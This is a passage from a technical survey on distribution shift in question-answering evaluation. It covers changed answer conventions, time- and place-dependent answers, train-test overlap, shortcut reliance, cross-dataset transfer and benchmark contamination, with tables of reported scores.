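The results of Awadalla and colleagues can't all count as covariate shift. Only the four sets from Miller and colleagues share SQuAD's way of collecting questions and answers. In the other 11, different people wrote the questions for different purposes, and the conventions for answers often differ. On NewsQA, people score about 10 F1 points lower than on SQuAD, as Miller and colleagues point out, so a drop there could come from harder questions or changed conventions as easily as from unfamiliar text. Averaging over all 15 datasets mixes these causes.

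The regular trend in F1 across models doesn't show whether the text or the reference answers changed. If the reference answers in a new dataset were all a few words longer, every model trained on SQuAD would lose F1, but the better ones would probably still score higher. If each model's F1 on the new dataset were plotted against its F1 on SQuAD, the points would lie near a line, just as they do when only the text changes.

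## Label shift: when the answers change

Longer reference answers can lower a model's F1 even when the text is no harder. Answers can differ between two datasets because the answering rule changes, so that the same question and passage get a different correct answer, or because the rule stays the same but the mix of answers changes, for example to more dates and fewer names. Only a changed rule alters p(a|q,c), the probability of an answer given the question and passage, so only that counts as label shift in the four-way scheme. A changed mix is usually covariate shift or prior probability shift.

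We can tell a change in the answering rule from a change in how common each answer is by asking whether the same question, with the same passage, would have a different correct answer in the other dataset. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test for language models, classifies questions in nearly this way, by whether the same question could have different correct answers in different regions because local rules differ. A question about the speed limit meets this criterion, but a question about the capital of Peru does not, because the answer is Lima everywhere. If a new dataset has more questions about Peru, "Lima" becomes a more common answer but the answering rule stays the same, whereas if its speed-limit questions come from another country, the rule has changed.

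### How much of a phrase to highlight

NewsQA's reference answer to "Where was Forrest killed?" is "in southwest Atlanta, Georgia", which includes the preposition. Another team might have told its annotators to highlight only the city's name. The table gives the F1 of three predictions under each convention.

| Prediction | Reference: "in southwest Atlanta, Georgia" | Reference: "Atlanta" |
|---|---|---|
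| in southwest Atlanta, Georgia | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| southwest Atlanta, Georgia | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Atlanta | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A reader that learned to give only the city names the right place, but under NewsQA's convention it gets an F1 of 0.40 and an exact match score of 0. Dua and colleagues left out exact match because a minor difference in annotation guidelines can give a reasonable answer no credit. F1 reduces this penalty but does not remove it. If a fifth of the reference answers were four-word phrases like this one, and the reader always dropped the preposition, it would lose about 3 points even if all its answers were correct.

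A language-model judge would probably accept the answer without the preposition. Whether the rule has changed therefore depends on which answers count as the same. If the strings must match exactly, "southwest Atlanta, Georgia" has gone from right to wrong, but it is still right if only the place matters.

A change in a convention like this is among the easiest rule changes to correct for, because one instruction or a few examples can convey it. Without either, a model has no information about the change.

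### Whether a question has an answer

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created SQuAD 2.0 by adding more than 50,000 questions that look answerable from the passage but are not. A system should abstain on these, and any span it gives scores 0. About half of the questions in the development and test sets are unanswerable, so a system that learned from SQuAD 1.1 to always pick a span can't score much above 50%.

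SQuAD 2.0 keeps the answers to the old questions and adds a kind of question that SQuAD 1.1 left out. This is not label shift, because p_s(a|q,c) is undefined for questions outside the source's support. It would be label shift only if annotators following two sets of guidelines had to answer the same question differently. For example, a question might ask in what year Forrest died when the article gives the date only as July 25. One team might tell annotators to infer the year from the article's publication date, while another might tell them to mark the question as unanswerable.

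One strong system of the time scored 86% F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66% on SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang trained it on SQuAD 2.0 for the second score, so the 20-point gap measures how much harder the new task is, not the effect of a shift.

The mix of answers in SQuAD 2.0 also differs between its training and test data. About a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with half of the test questions. Systems usually abstain when their estimated probability of "no answer" passes a threshold, and researchers tune that threshold on the development set, which has the same proportion of unanswerable questions as the test set. This tuning serves the same purpose as correcting for a new prior.

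### Answers that depend on the date

The answer to "How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?" was 9 in September 2017 and 10 in September 2019. The example comes from Zhang and Choi's (2021) *SituatedQA*, a study of questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. They estimate that about 16.5% of the questions in the open-domain version of Natural Questions are of this kind.

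For a closed-book model, a new date means label shift, while an open-domain system should need only a newer document collection. Zhang and Choi tested this with Karpukhin and colleagues' system, trained on question-answer pairs collected around 2018. They compared its performance on questions whose answers had stayed the same since 2018 and questions whose answers had changed by February 2021. The table gives exact match in percent.

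| System | Same answer (267 questions) | New answer (209 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, Wikipedia of December 2018 | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| Retrieval, Wikipedia of February 2021 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| Same, with further training on newer answers | 28.1 | 17.2 |
| Closed-book | 28.8 | 5.3 |

Using the newer Wikipedia narrowed the gap between the two groups only from 20 points to 15. Some of the remaining gap may reflect difficulty, because questions with changing answers often ask for counts and records. But further training on newer answers added 5.7 points for questions with new answers and only 1.5 for the others, so outdated training data probably also explains some of the gap.

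Old benchmarks have the reverse problem, where a model knows the new answer but the reference answer is out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) identified the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks and searched the web for their answers as of July 2025. The reference answer was outdated for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 37% in TriviaQA and 64% in BoolQ.

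The BoolQ figure is hard to believe. BoolQ has only yes/no questions, so even answers chosen by coin toss would disagree with the reference answers only half the time. The search procedure also made mistakes, as annotators judged only about 90% of a sample of its answers to be accurate. The result that GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer to 24.06% of time-sensitive Natural Questions should also be treated with caution. It would mean the model gave the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed. Jiang and colleagues had used the same model to extract the "current" answers from the search results, so the two sets of answers may share some errors.

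They also gave models BoolQ's original passages. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers agreed with current facts 2.7 points more often than with the benchmark. With them, its answers agreed with the benchmark 12.2 points more often than with current facts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that old passages lead models to give obsolete answers. But this is correct behaviour for a reader, because its task is to answer from the passage, and p(a|q,c) has not changed.

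Knowing which answers are likely to change would help researchers decide which ones to recheck. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer should change, from "within an hour" to "never". A language model assigned the classes, which matched human judgment for 76% of a sample. About 28% of the questions have no fixed rate of change. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and then stays the same for years, so no single rechecking schedule suits that question.

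### Current systems and changing answers

Systems that search the web now handle many changes of this kind well. On RealTimeQA, a benchmark of questions about current news, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% by 2024. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the top models reach about 95% on questions written from each day's news. Those questions differ from RealTimeQA's, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

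*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually pure case of label shift. The wording of each financial question stays fixed, such as one about a share's latest closing price, while a program computes a new reference answer every day. Between September 14 and 16, 2026, the answers to 76 of 109 questions (70%) changed at least once, partly because Wang and colleagues chose questions whose data update daily. Repeating the previous day's answer failed on 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third.

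Six models with web search scored between 70.9% and 76.7%. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues tested three models on 85 questions on September 14 and 16. The answers to 56 of them changed between those dates. On those 56, one model got 39 right on both dates, and the other two improved from 36 to 42 and from 38 to 41. On the 29 questions whose answers stayed the same, the three models got 3, 6 and 5 fewer right on September 16. The comparison used few questions and ran each model once per day, but there is no evidence in these results that changed answers are harder for models that look them up.

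Many of the remaining errors came from definitions. Some models gave the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds as 1.247%, a figure from a data aggregator, while the reference answer was the official 1.2439%. As with Forrest's place of death, the models found the right fact but reported it under another convention.

Laws are harder, because an old version remains correct for the period in which it applied. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) tests nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025, with the relevant documents supplied. GPT-5.2 had the best average, 68.5%. It scored 86.6% when the question named the document that contained the answer, 75.3% when the question gave a date and the model had to work out which version was in force, and 59.7% when it also had to calculate the date from a phrase such as "three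 years later". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on that last group, with 68.0%. The marking is strict, since an answer that needs only one date gets no credit if that date is wrong.

The models did worst when the prompt began with a false statement about which version applied. Even with the correct documents in the prompt, none scored above 27.6%. All nine are now well behind the strongest models, which may do better.

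### Answers that depend on the place

The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and October 1, 1996 in Nigeria. Zhang and Choi found few questions whose answers depend on place in existing datasets, because annotators who disagree about which country a question refers to tend to reject it. To get more, Zhang and Choi deleted the place names from questions that had them.

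They then tried adding the missing context to the question, such as "in Tokyo" or "as of 2017". The retrieval system's exact match on place-dependent questions rose from 6.1% to 25.0%. Adding dates did not help, and the score on the set of dated questions went from 19.4% to 18.6%. That set included 400 questions whose answers never change, such as who composed the music for the first Harry Potter film. On these, an irrelevant date lowered the score from 44.2% to 28.8%. Further training on questions with dates raised that score to 39.8% and the score for the whole set to 23.0%. Adding a date or place to the question turns label shift into covariate shift, but the model may still handle the new wording badly.

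Models can also assume a location when a question doesn't name one. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) translated 44 questions that named no country, such as "When does the tax year end?", into 12 languages and measured how often 32 models gave the American answer. In languages other than English, the models gave it in 50% of responses on average, compared with an expected 26%. The expected figure was above zero because other countries sometimes share the American answer. Indonesia, for example, also has a legal drinking age of 21.

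This is less damaging than it sounds because the most common pattern, in 17.5% of responses, was to give a correct local answer and add the American one. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5% of responses. A model that gives a user in France only the American tax year has learned the answering rule for the wrong country.

### When training and test contradict each other

Researchers rarely use label shift to test generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues explain that if the same example has contradictory labels in training and test, it is unclear which decision would count as generalising well. Suppose every training example teaches a model to highlight "in southwest Atlanta, Georgia", but the test set accepts only "Atlanta". A model that has learned its task perfectly would fail, and it could pass only by departing from its training. A low score would show that the two datasets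 disagree, which researchers could find out without a model.

The argument is strongest for arbitrary conventions, where nothing in the input or the world determines the right choice, and weaker for facts. A model that answers a question about today's share price from memory makes an avoidable mistake, because it could have searched or said that its information was old. Good behaviour is therefore fairly clear, even though the same question had a different answer during training. This is why LiveSearch works as a test. It would not work for closed-book models, which could only guess or abstain.

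The usual remedies that Hupkes and colleagues describe, retraining the model or adding an indicator to the input, both supply the missing information. This removes the contradiction, so the test then measures how well the model uses that information.

### The same rule with a different mix of answers

A model can also score lower when the correct answer to each question stays the same. This happened when Dua and colleagues trained a BioASQ reader on four mixes of answers. They also trained a retriever on each mix. They chose BioASQ because their source model did reasonably well on it even with Wikipedia passages, so they could keep the passages the same throughout.

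| How they chose the answers | Reader F1 | Retriever Acc@100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.50 | 45.35 |
| Most frequent | 38.18 | 39.33 |
| Evenly across entity types | 39.07 | 50.02 |
| Same mix of types as BioASQ's answers | 41.33 | 47.48 |

The reader did best when its training data had the same mix of answer types as the target, while the retriever did best when the types were evenly spread. This is probably because a reader must choose among several candidate answers in its passages, so learning which types are common helps. A retriever doesn't give answers and probably gains more from training on every type. The reader used passages from BM25, so the retriever's score didn't affect the reader's F1.

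Nobody knows the target's mix before labelling some examples, so Dua and colleagues used the even spread in their later experiments. Each number is a single score, so small gaps, such as the 0.9 points between an even spread and the most frequent entities, could be due to chance.

### Answers in the first sentence

The position of the answer in the passage can matter as much as its type. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on SQuAD examples whose answers were all in the first sentence of the passage. On ordinary SQuAD questions, with their original passages and answers, it scored only 37.48%.

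In the four-way scheme this is covariate shift, since p(a|q,c) stayed the same and only passages with the answer in a particular place became more common. It also illustrates Ben-David's objection to relying on the assumption that p(a|q,c) is unchanged, because the rule "look in the first sentence" fits every training example.

Ko and colleagues' best remedy was to combine the model's probabilities during training with a table of how often answers occurred at each position. The table accounted for the position pattern, so the model had to learn the rest from the text. They removed the table at test time, and the score rose to 81.64%. The method resembles the correction for a new prior, which divides out the source frequencies, but it does the division during training.

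### Tennis and skiing

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018) rearranged existing datasets of questions about pictures so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For "what sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They called the new versions VQA-CP, for visual question answering under changing priors, and these became an influential benchmark. One standard model scored about 52% on the original data and about 25% on the rearranged version.

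The correct answer for a picture of a skier is "skiing" in both splits, so the answering rule does not change for a model that uses the picture. For a model that ignores the picture, the input is only the question, and the usual answer to that question changes from "tennis" to "skiing". The shift is covariate shift for the first model and label shift for the second, as it was for readers and closed-book models.

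The benchmark became a standard test of whether models use the picture. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) criticised how researchers used the benchmark. Most published methods relied on knowing how Agrawal and colleagues had made the split. Suppose the answers to one type of yes/no question are 80% "no" in training and 80% "yes" in the test. A model that ignores the picture and always gives the more common training answer scores 20%, while one that always gives the opposite answer scores 80%. The second model would beat one that uses every picture and is right 75% of the time.

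Teney and colleagues also found that researchers had used the test set to choose between versions of their models. Many had retrained the model on a more balanced dataset to show that a method still worked on ordinary data, so no single model had to do well in both settings. In the example, a model that always does the opposite of its training data would score only 20% on new data with the training mix. Some very simple methods, including one that gives answers at random, beat the best published results on certain question types.

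This criticism undermines many of the proposed remedies, but not the original observation that models trained on a skewed mix of answers come to depend on that mix. To test a remedy fairly, researchers can set aside some data with the training mix and some with a different mix, and require one trained model to do well on both.

### One group of annotators for both datasets

A practical way to find out whether the answering rule has changed is to have one group of people answer questions from both datasets.

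1. Draw 200 examples from each dataset, passages included, and shuffle them together.
2. Let the annotators practise on other source examples until they know what its answers look like.
3. Have them answer all 400 without feedback.
4. Compare their answers with each dataset's own reference answers.

If the annotators agree with both sets of reference answers about equally often, the rule for choosing answers has probably stayed the same, and any difference in how often each type of answer occurs is a change of mix. Miller and colleagues did something similar when they answered questions about Amazon reviews after practising on SQuAD. With 200 examples from each dataset, a fall in agreement from 85% to 70% would be more than three times its standard error of about 4 points. A check of this size can therefore detect a large change but could miss one of 5 points.

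Lower agreement on the target can also mean that its questions are harder or its reference answers are worse. Scoring the answers both by exact match and with a judge who compares meanings helps to separate these causes. If only exact match falls, the cause is probably a different convention for marking answer spans. If both scores fall, someone has to read the disagreements to find the cause.

For questions that depend on a place, *MAPLE* (2026) has annotators check whether each answer in a pair is correct in its own country and whether the correct answer really changes between the two countries. This distinguishes a changed rule from a mistake in one of the datasets. The same checks work for two dates, provided the annotators know which date each answer refers to.

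The annotators must also know enough to answer both kinds of question. People without medical training could disagree with BioASQ's reference answers because they don't know the answers, which would look like a changed rule. For such a dataset, the annotators should be specialists, who can also answer general questions about Wikipedia articles.

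## No shift, full shift and shift that cannot be checked

When researchers split one dataset at random, the training and test questions come from the same population, so there is no shift. But the score may not show how much a model depends on having seen nearly the same question before.

### Repeated questions in a random split

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three benchmarks with random splits: Natural Questions, TriviaQA (quiz questions from trivia websites) and WebQuestions (taken from Google's search suggestions). No question appears word for word in both the training and the test data. For 1,000 test questions from each benchmark, annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any paraphrases with the same answer.

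Between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training data, and most of these differed by only a word or two. For example, the Natural Questions test set contains "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set has the same question with "does" instead of "plays". Between 58% and 72% of test questions had an answer that was also the answer to some training question.

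The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions for each part of the test set. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) is an open-domain system that reads 100 retrieved passages together, and BART is a smaller closed-book model than T5. The last row is a lookup that returns the answer to the most similar training question.

| System | All | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
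| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues' system | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than the lookup. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test set, so they contribute 0.325 × 67.6 = 22.0 points to BART's score of 26.5.

Importance weighting can estimate how each system would score if repeated questions were removed. Of the remaining test questions, 46% have a repeated answer and 54% do not, which gives scores of about 41 for FiD, 26 for Karpukhin and colleagues' system, 15 for T5 and 5 for BART. Karpukhin and colleagues' system then leads T5 by 11 points instead of 5. This is a covariate shift because the remaining questions keep their answers.

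Whether the repeats are a flaw depends on the population of interest. People do type the same questions into search engines, and the original scores are the relevant ones for a service whose users often ask the same questions. The gap between the columns also overstates the effect of memorisation alone, because the parts differ in difficulty. For example, one of the answers that does not recur in training is "1,020 – 1,080 kg", which few systems would write in exactly that form.

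### New combinations and new names

Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, divided the unfamiliar questions further. A program split each question into its question word, its verb, any names with a Wikipedia page and the remaining phrases. Liu and colleagues then sorted the test questions into three groups, which annotators checked:

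- Overlap: a single training question contains all the parts.
- New combination: every part occurs somewhere in the training questions, but no one question has them all.
- New entity: the question names something that no training question names.

"When is the next scandal episode coming out" is a new combination, because the training set asks the same thing about a different series.

| System and dataset | All | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
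|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, Natural Questions | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues' system, Natural Questions | 41.3 | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5, Natural Questions | 36.6 | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART, Natural Questions | 26.5 | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| FiD, TriviaQA | 67.7 | 90.4 | 58.1 | 66.2 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues' system, TriviaQA | 57.9 | 82.3 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| BART, TriviaQA | 26.8 | 78.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

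The closed-book models did worst on new entities, as expected, since they have to answer from memory. On new combinations in Natural Questions, 63.2% of T5's answers were also answers in the training set.

The systems with a retriever did worse on new combinations than on new entities. Retrieval does not explain this difference. Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever put the answer in its top 20 passages for 74.7% of new combinations and 75.4% of questions with new entities, against 89.5% of overlapping questions. New names in themselves also did little harm. Liu and colleagues took 100 questions with new names and replaced each name, in the question and in the passages, with one from the training questions. FiD's answer stayed the same for 73 of them.

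Among new combinations for which the retriever had found the answer, accuracy was lower when the name appeared more often in the training questions. Many of the most frequent names were countries, about which Wikipedia has many similar passages. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD answered 2.2 million, which is the number of farms. The correct figure, 3.2 million, was in the same article. Other questions with frequent names were ambiguous. For the average salary of a US congressman, the reference answer was the 2012 figure, and FiD gave the 2008 figure.

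All of these questions come from a random split, so there is no shift between the training and test sets. The overall score averages over groups of questions, and the same system can score 79 on one group and 40 on another.

### Different benchmarks with the same shortcuts

A model can also do well on a random split by using a shortcut, a cue that usually leads to the right answer without being part of the task. The usual safeguard is to test the model on a different benchmark, but this fails if the same cue works on both. Suppose the answer to 90% of the questions in each benchmark is the name that appears closest to the question's words in the text. A model that always picks that name scores 90% on both and beats a model that understands the text but makes enough mistakes to score 85%.

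In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They collected popular reader models trained on SQuAD, trained some more themselves, and ranked them all twice, once by exact match on other datasets and once by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that is close to the question's words or that has the expected entity type. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it does not, and computed how much lower a model's accuracy was on the second group.

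They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order. The ranking by ordinary SQuAD validation score had a τ of 0.70 with the average shortcut ranking, so the two agreed on about 85% of pairs. The τ for TriviaQA was above 0.8, and those for NewsQA and a set of deliberately misleading questions were slightly higher than SQuAD's. SearchQA's τ was only 0.25. For Natural Questions it was 0.09, which means agreement on about 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Using NewsQA or Natural Questions to choose the most robust model could lead to one that relies on shortcuts 23% more than the best choice.

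Štefánik and colleagues trained the same kind of model on each dataset to see whether the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on Natural Questions relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about as much as a model trained on SQuAD did, and those trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on them about five times as much. TriviaQA was therefore the best dataset for exposing shortcuts but one of the worst for training. The cause is unclear, but Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and Natural Questions mostly test whether a model can handle their unusual formatting, such as markers between snippets.

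The comparison probably favours SQuAD, because the shortcut scores and the ordinary SQuAD score come from the same validation questions. A low τ means that a good score on an unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts. But the comparison covers only known shortcuts, so a low τ does not make Natural Questions a bad test of everything else.

### Transfer between benchmarks built in different ways

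Testing a model on a second benchmark usually changes the text, the questions and the answer conventions at once. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) fine-tuned BERT on each of five datasets and tested each resulting model on all five. They converted every dataset to the format of SQuAD 2.0, in which some questions have no answer. One of the five, QuAC, consists of conversations in which one crowdworker questions another about a Wikipedia article. The table gives F1 scores, with training sets in the rows and test sets in the columns.

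| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

In every column, the model trained on that dataset scored highest. Comparing scores along a row exaggerates the effect of training on a different dataset, because some tests are harder than others. The SQuAD model scored 55.4 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD, but even the model trained on QuAC scored only 33.3 there, partly because Sen and Saffari removed the earlier turns of each conversation, on which many questions depend. So 42.3 of the 55.4 points reflect a harder test, and the remaining 13.1 reflect training on the wrong dataset. On NewsQA, the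 TriviaQA model scored 49.6 points lower than the model trained on NewsQA, so nearly all of its drop came from the mismatch.

Some of the scores are not evidence of transfer. About half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains gets an F1 of about 50. The four models trained on other datasets scored between 39.4 and 53.5 on it. When Sen and Saffari removed the questions and left only the passages, the SQuAD model still scored 49.5 on SQuAD, and the QuAC model scored 20.2 on QuAC, about the same as the other four models did with the questions. The credit SQuAD gives for abstaining may explain the scores of up to 53.5 better than Sen and Saffari's reading, which is that SQuAD is an easy test.

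The datasets differ in many other ways. The last three columns give average lengths in words.

| Dataset | Who asked | Text | Question | Passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers who saw the paragraph | Wikipedia | 10 | 120 | 3 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | Wikipedia | 15 | 746 | 2 |
| Natural Questions | Google users | Wikipedia | 9 | 96 | 4 |
| QuAC | Crowdworkers in conversation | Wikipedia | 7 | 395 | 14 |
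| NewsQA | Crowdworkers who saw a summary | CNN | 8 | 709 | 4 |

Answer length alone can cost a lot. Three correct words from a 14-word reference answer get an F1 of only 0.35.

Full shift is the natural name for such a transfer, because both the inputs and the conventions for answering have changed. Strictly speaking, the definitions leave the type open, because the two datasets share almost no inputs. The model trained on SQuAD scored 19 points lower on NewsQA than the model trained there, but nobody can tell how much of that gap each difference between the datasets caused. NewsQA uses news text, its passages are six times as long, its questioners had not read them, and a different share of its questions is unanswerable. Measuring the effect of each difference would require datasets that differ in one respect at a time, like those of Miller and colleagues, who changed only the text.

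Having more datasets does not solve this. For a larger competition, described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted 18 datasets to one format. Ten teams trained systems on six of them, and the organisers tested the systems on the other 12. The best system had an F1 of 84.1 on new questions from the six training datasets and 72.5 on the other 12. The organisers' BERT baseline scored 76.3 and 61.8.

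During development, the teams could check their systems on some examples from six of the 12 test datasets. The other six were secret until the end. The best system scored 68.9 on the first six and 76.1 on the secret six, so the datasets' difficulty mattered more than whether the teams had been able to prepare for them.

The common format required every answer to be a span of the passage, which removed some differences in convention. For example, Fisch and colleagues discarded NewsQA's unanswerable questions and kept only the DROP questions whose answers occur in the text. But for multiple-choice datasets, they kept only the question and the correct answer, which introduced a new problem. If a passage contains a second correct answer that was not among the options, the scoring program marks it wrong. They removed questions that obviously depended on the options and checked random examples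 by hand.

Fisch and colleagues also averaged the best system's scores by type of dataset. Datasets whose questions were written independently of the passage averaged 73.0, and the rest 72.2. Wikipedia datasets averaged 73.4, and those from textbooks, exams and science articles 68.2. These averages hide wide variation among the Wikipedia datasets. The best score on DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities, was 61.5, while the best score on RelationExtraction, which has template questions on passages of about 30 tokens, was 89.0.

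Fisch and colleagues tried one more thing that bears on the cause. They trained the baseline further on examples from each of the six datasets with development data, usually about 1,500 of them. Its F1 rose by only 4.6 points on average. If the loss were mostly due to conventions such as answer length, that many examples should have repaired more of it, so the conventions probably explain only a part. (Dua and colleagues did assign types to SearchQA, NewsQA and CliCR, but they did so from a trained model's behaviour on about 100 labelled examples.)

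### Pretraining, fine-tuning and test

So far, this report has treated the source as one known training set. But BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia before Sen and Saffari trained it on any questions, so SQuAD's Wikipedia passages were not new to any of their five models. To account for pretraining, Hupkes and colleagues distinguish the pretraining, training (or fine-tuning) and test distributions, and a shift can occur between any two of them. The label "multiple shifts" does not specify which combination of these shifts is present.

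The combinations can be worked out because if p(y|x) is the same in pretraining and fine-tuning, and in fine-tuning and testing, it is also the same in pretraining and testing. The table assumes that all three distributions cover the same inputs.

| Pretraining to fine-tuning | Fine-tuning to test | Pretraining to test |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Any type | That same type |
| Covariate | Covariate | Covariate or none |
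| Label | Label | Label or none |
| Covariate | Label | Full |
| Full | Covariate | Full or label |
| Full | Full | Any type |

The second row has a common example. A model is pretrained on web pages of all kinds, fine-tuned to answer questions about Wikipedia, and then tested on medical questions. The last step moves the inputs back towards the pretraining data, so a good score may be due to medical text in pretraining rather than to anything the model learned about generalising from Wikipedia.

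Hupkes and colleagues use the label "assumed shift" for experiments in which nobody checked the shift. Sometimes the researchers had the training data but did not analyse them, and sometimes they had no access to them. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes tasks meant to measure generalisation, but the training data of the models it was used on are not public. Hupkes and colleagues found that the share of assumed shifts had been rising in the work they reviewed, which goes up to 2022, and they attribute the rise to the growing use of huge general-purpose corpora. Developers of the strongest models still disclose little about their training data, so anyone who reports one of these models' results on a "new" domain is usually assuming a shift.

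### Test questions in the training data

Test questions that a researcher assumes are new to the model may in fact be in its training data. This is called contamination. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text and looked up items from 24 benchmarks. They counted an item as "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred in the text. In DCLM-baseline, a large public training corpus, 27.7% of the items they checked from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were dirty. Across all the benchmarks, 82.6% of the dirty items in that corpus appeared with the correct answer, in the same form as in the benchmark.

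SQuAD had the highest figure, 40.1%, but for reading comprehension Xu and colleagues looked up the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, so a model trained on this corpus has probably seen many of the passages but not SQuAD's questions about them. This makes the passages less new without giving away the answers. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, calls a similar effect indirect leakage and recommends taking pretraining and test data from different sources.

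Researchers can search training data only when the data are public. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, instead looked for leaks in the output of four open models that had been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set. The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, any options or passage, and the correct answer.

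ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, while the other three models reproduced none of it. All four reproduced less than 0.5% of TriviaQA and between 1.9% and 3.3% of DROP.

They then recomputed every score with the leaked questions marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last. On OpenBookQA it fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but the lower figure should not be read as the model's real ability. Of the test's 500 questions, 427 had leaked, and ERNIE answered 71 of the remaining 73 correctly, or 97%. The scores don't show whether it had also seen those 73 without writing them out, or whether it could have answered most of the test without a leak.

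A leak can also stay hidden from the developers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, entered the model's training data through a collection that was supposed to contain only paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout that stage of training and saw no sudden jump. New benchmarks are also hard to keep clean because websites and derived datasets quickly copy them, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out.

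Contamination is separate from the four types of shift, which compare two populations. It concerns how the samples were drawn. Training and test questions can come from the same population, with no shift, and the score will still be too high if the test questions are in the training set. The near-duplicates that Lewis and colleagues found also raise scores without any shift, but they arose by chance from a fair random split.

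A model that writes out a long test question without being shown it has almost certainly seen it in training, but a model that doesn't may have seen it too. A match can also mislead when the questions are related. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can often write the other.

### Shift against a known fine-tuning set

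One way around undisclosed pretraining data is to hold them constant. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this in their LENS study, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They made 27 fine-tuning sets from WildChat, a collection of a million real user prompts to OpenAI's models, with the responses. They then trained three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each set, for a total of 81 models and 4.68 million training prompts.

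Each of the 192 settings pairs a fine-tuning set with test prompts from a later month, another group of users or another place. For example, a model fine-tuned on prompts from California answers prompts from Tokyo. GPT-4o compares each response with that of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on other prompts from Tokyo, and judges which is better. Since both models have the same pretraining, a consistent difference must come from the fine-tuning data.

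Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift in the prompts with several scores, including MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and is close to 1 when they are alike. Two random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96. The results in the table are averages over the three base models.

| What changes | MAUVE | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
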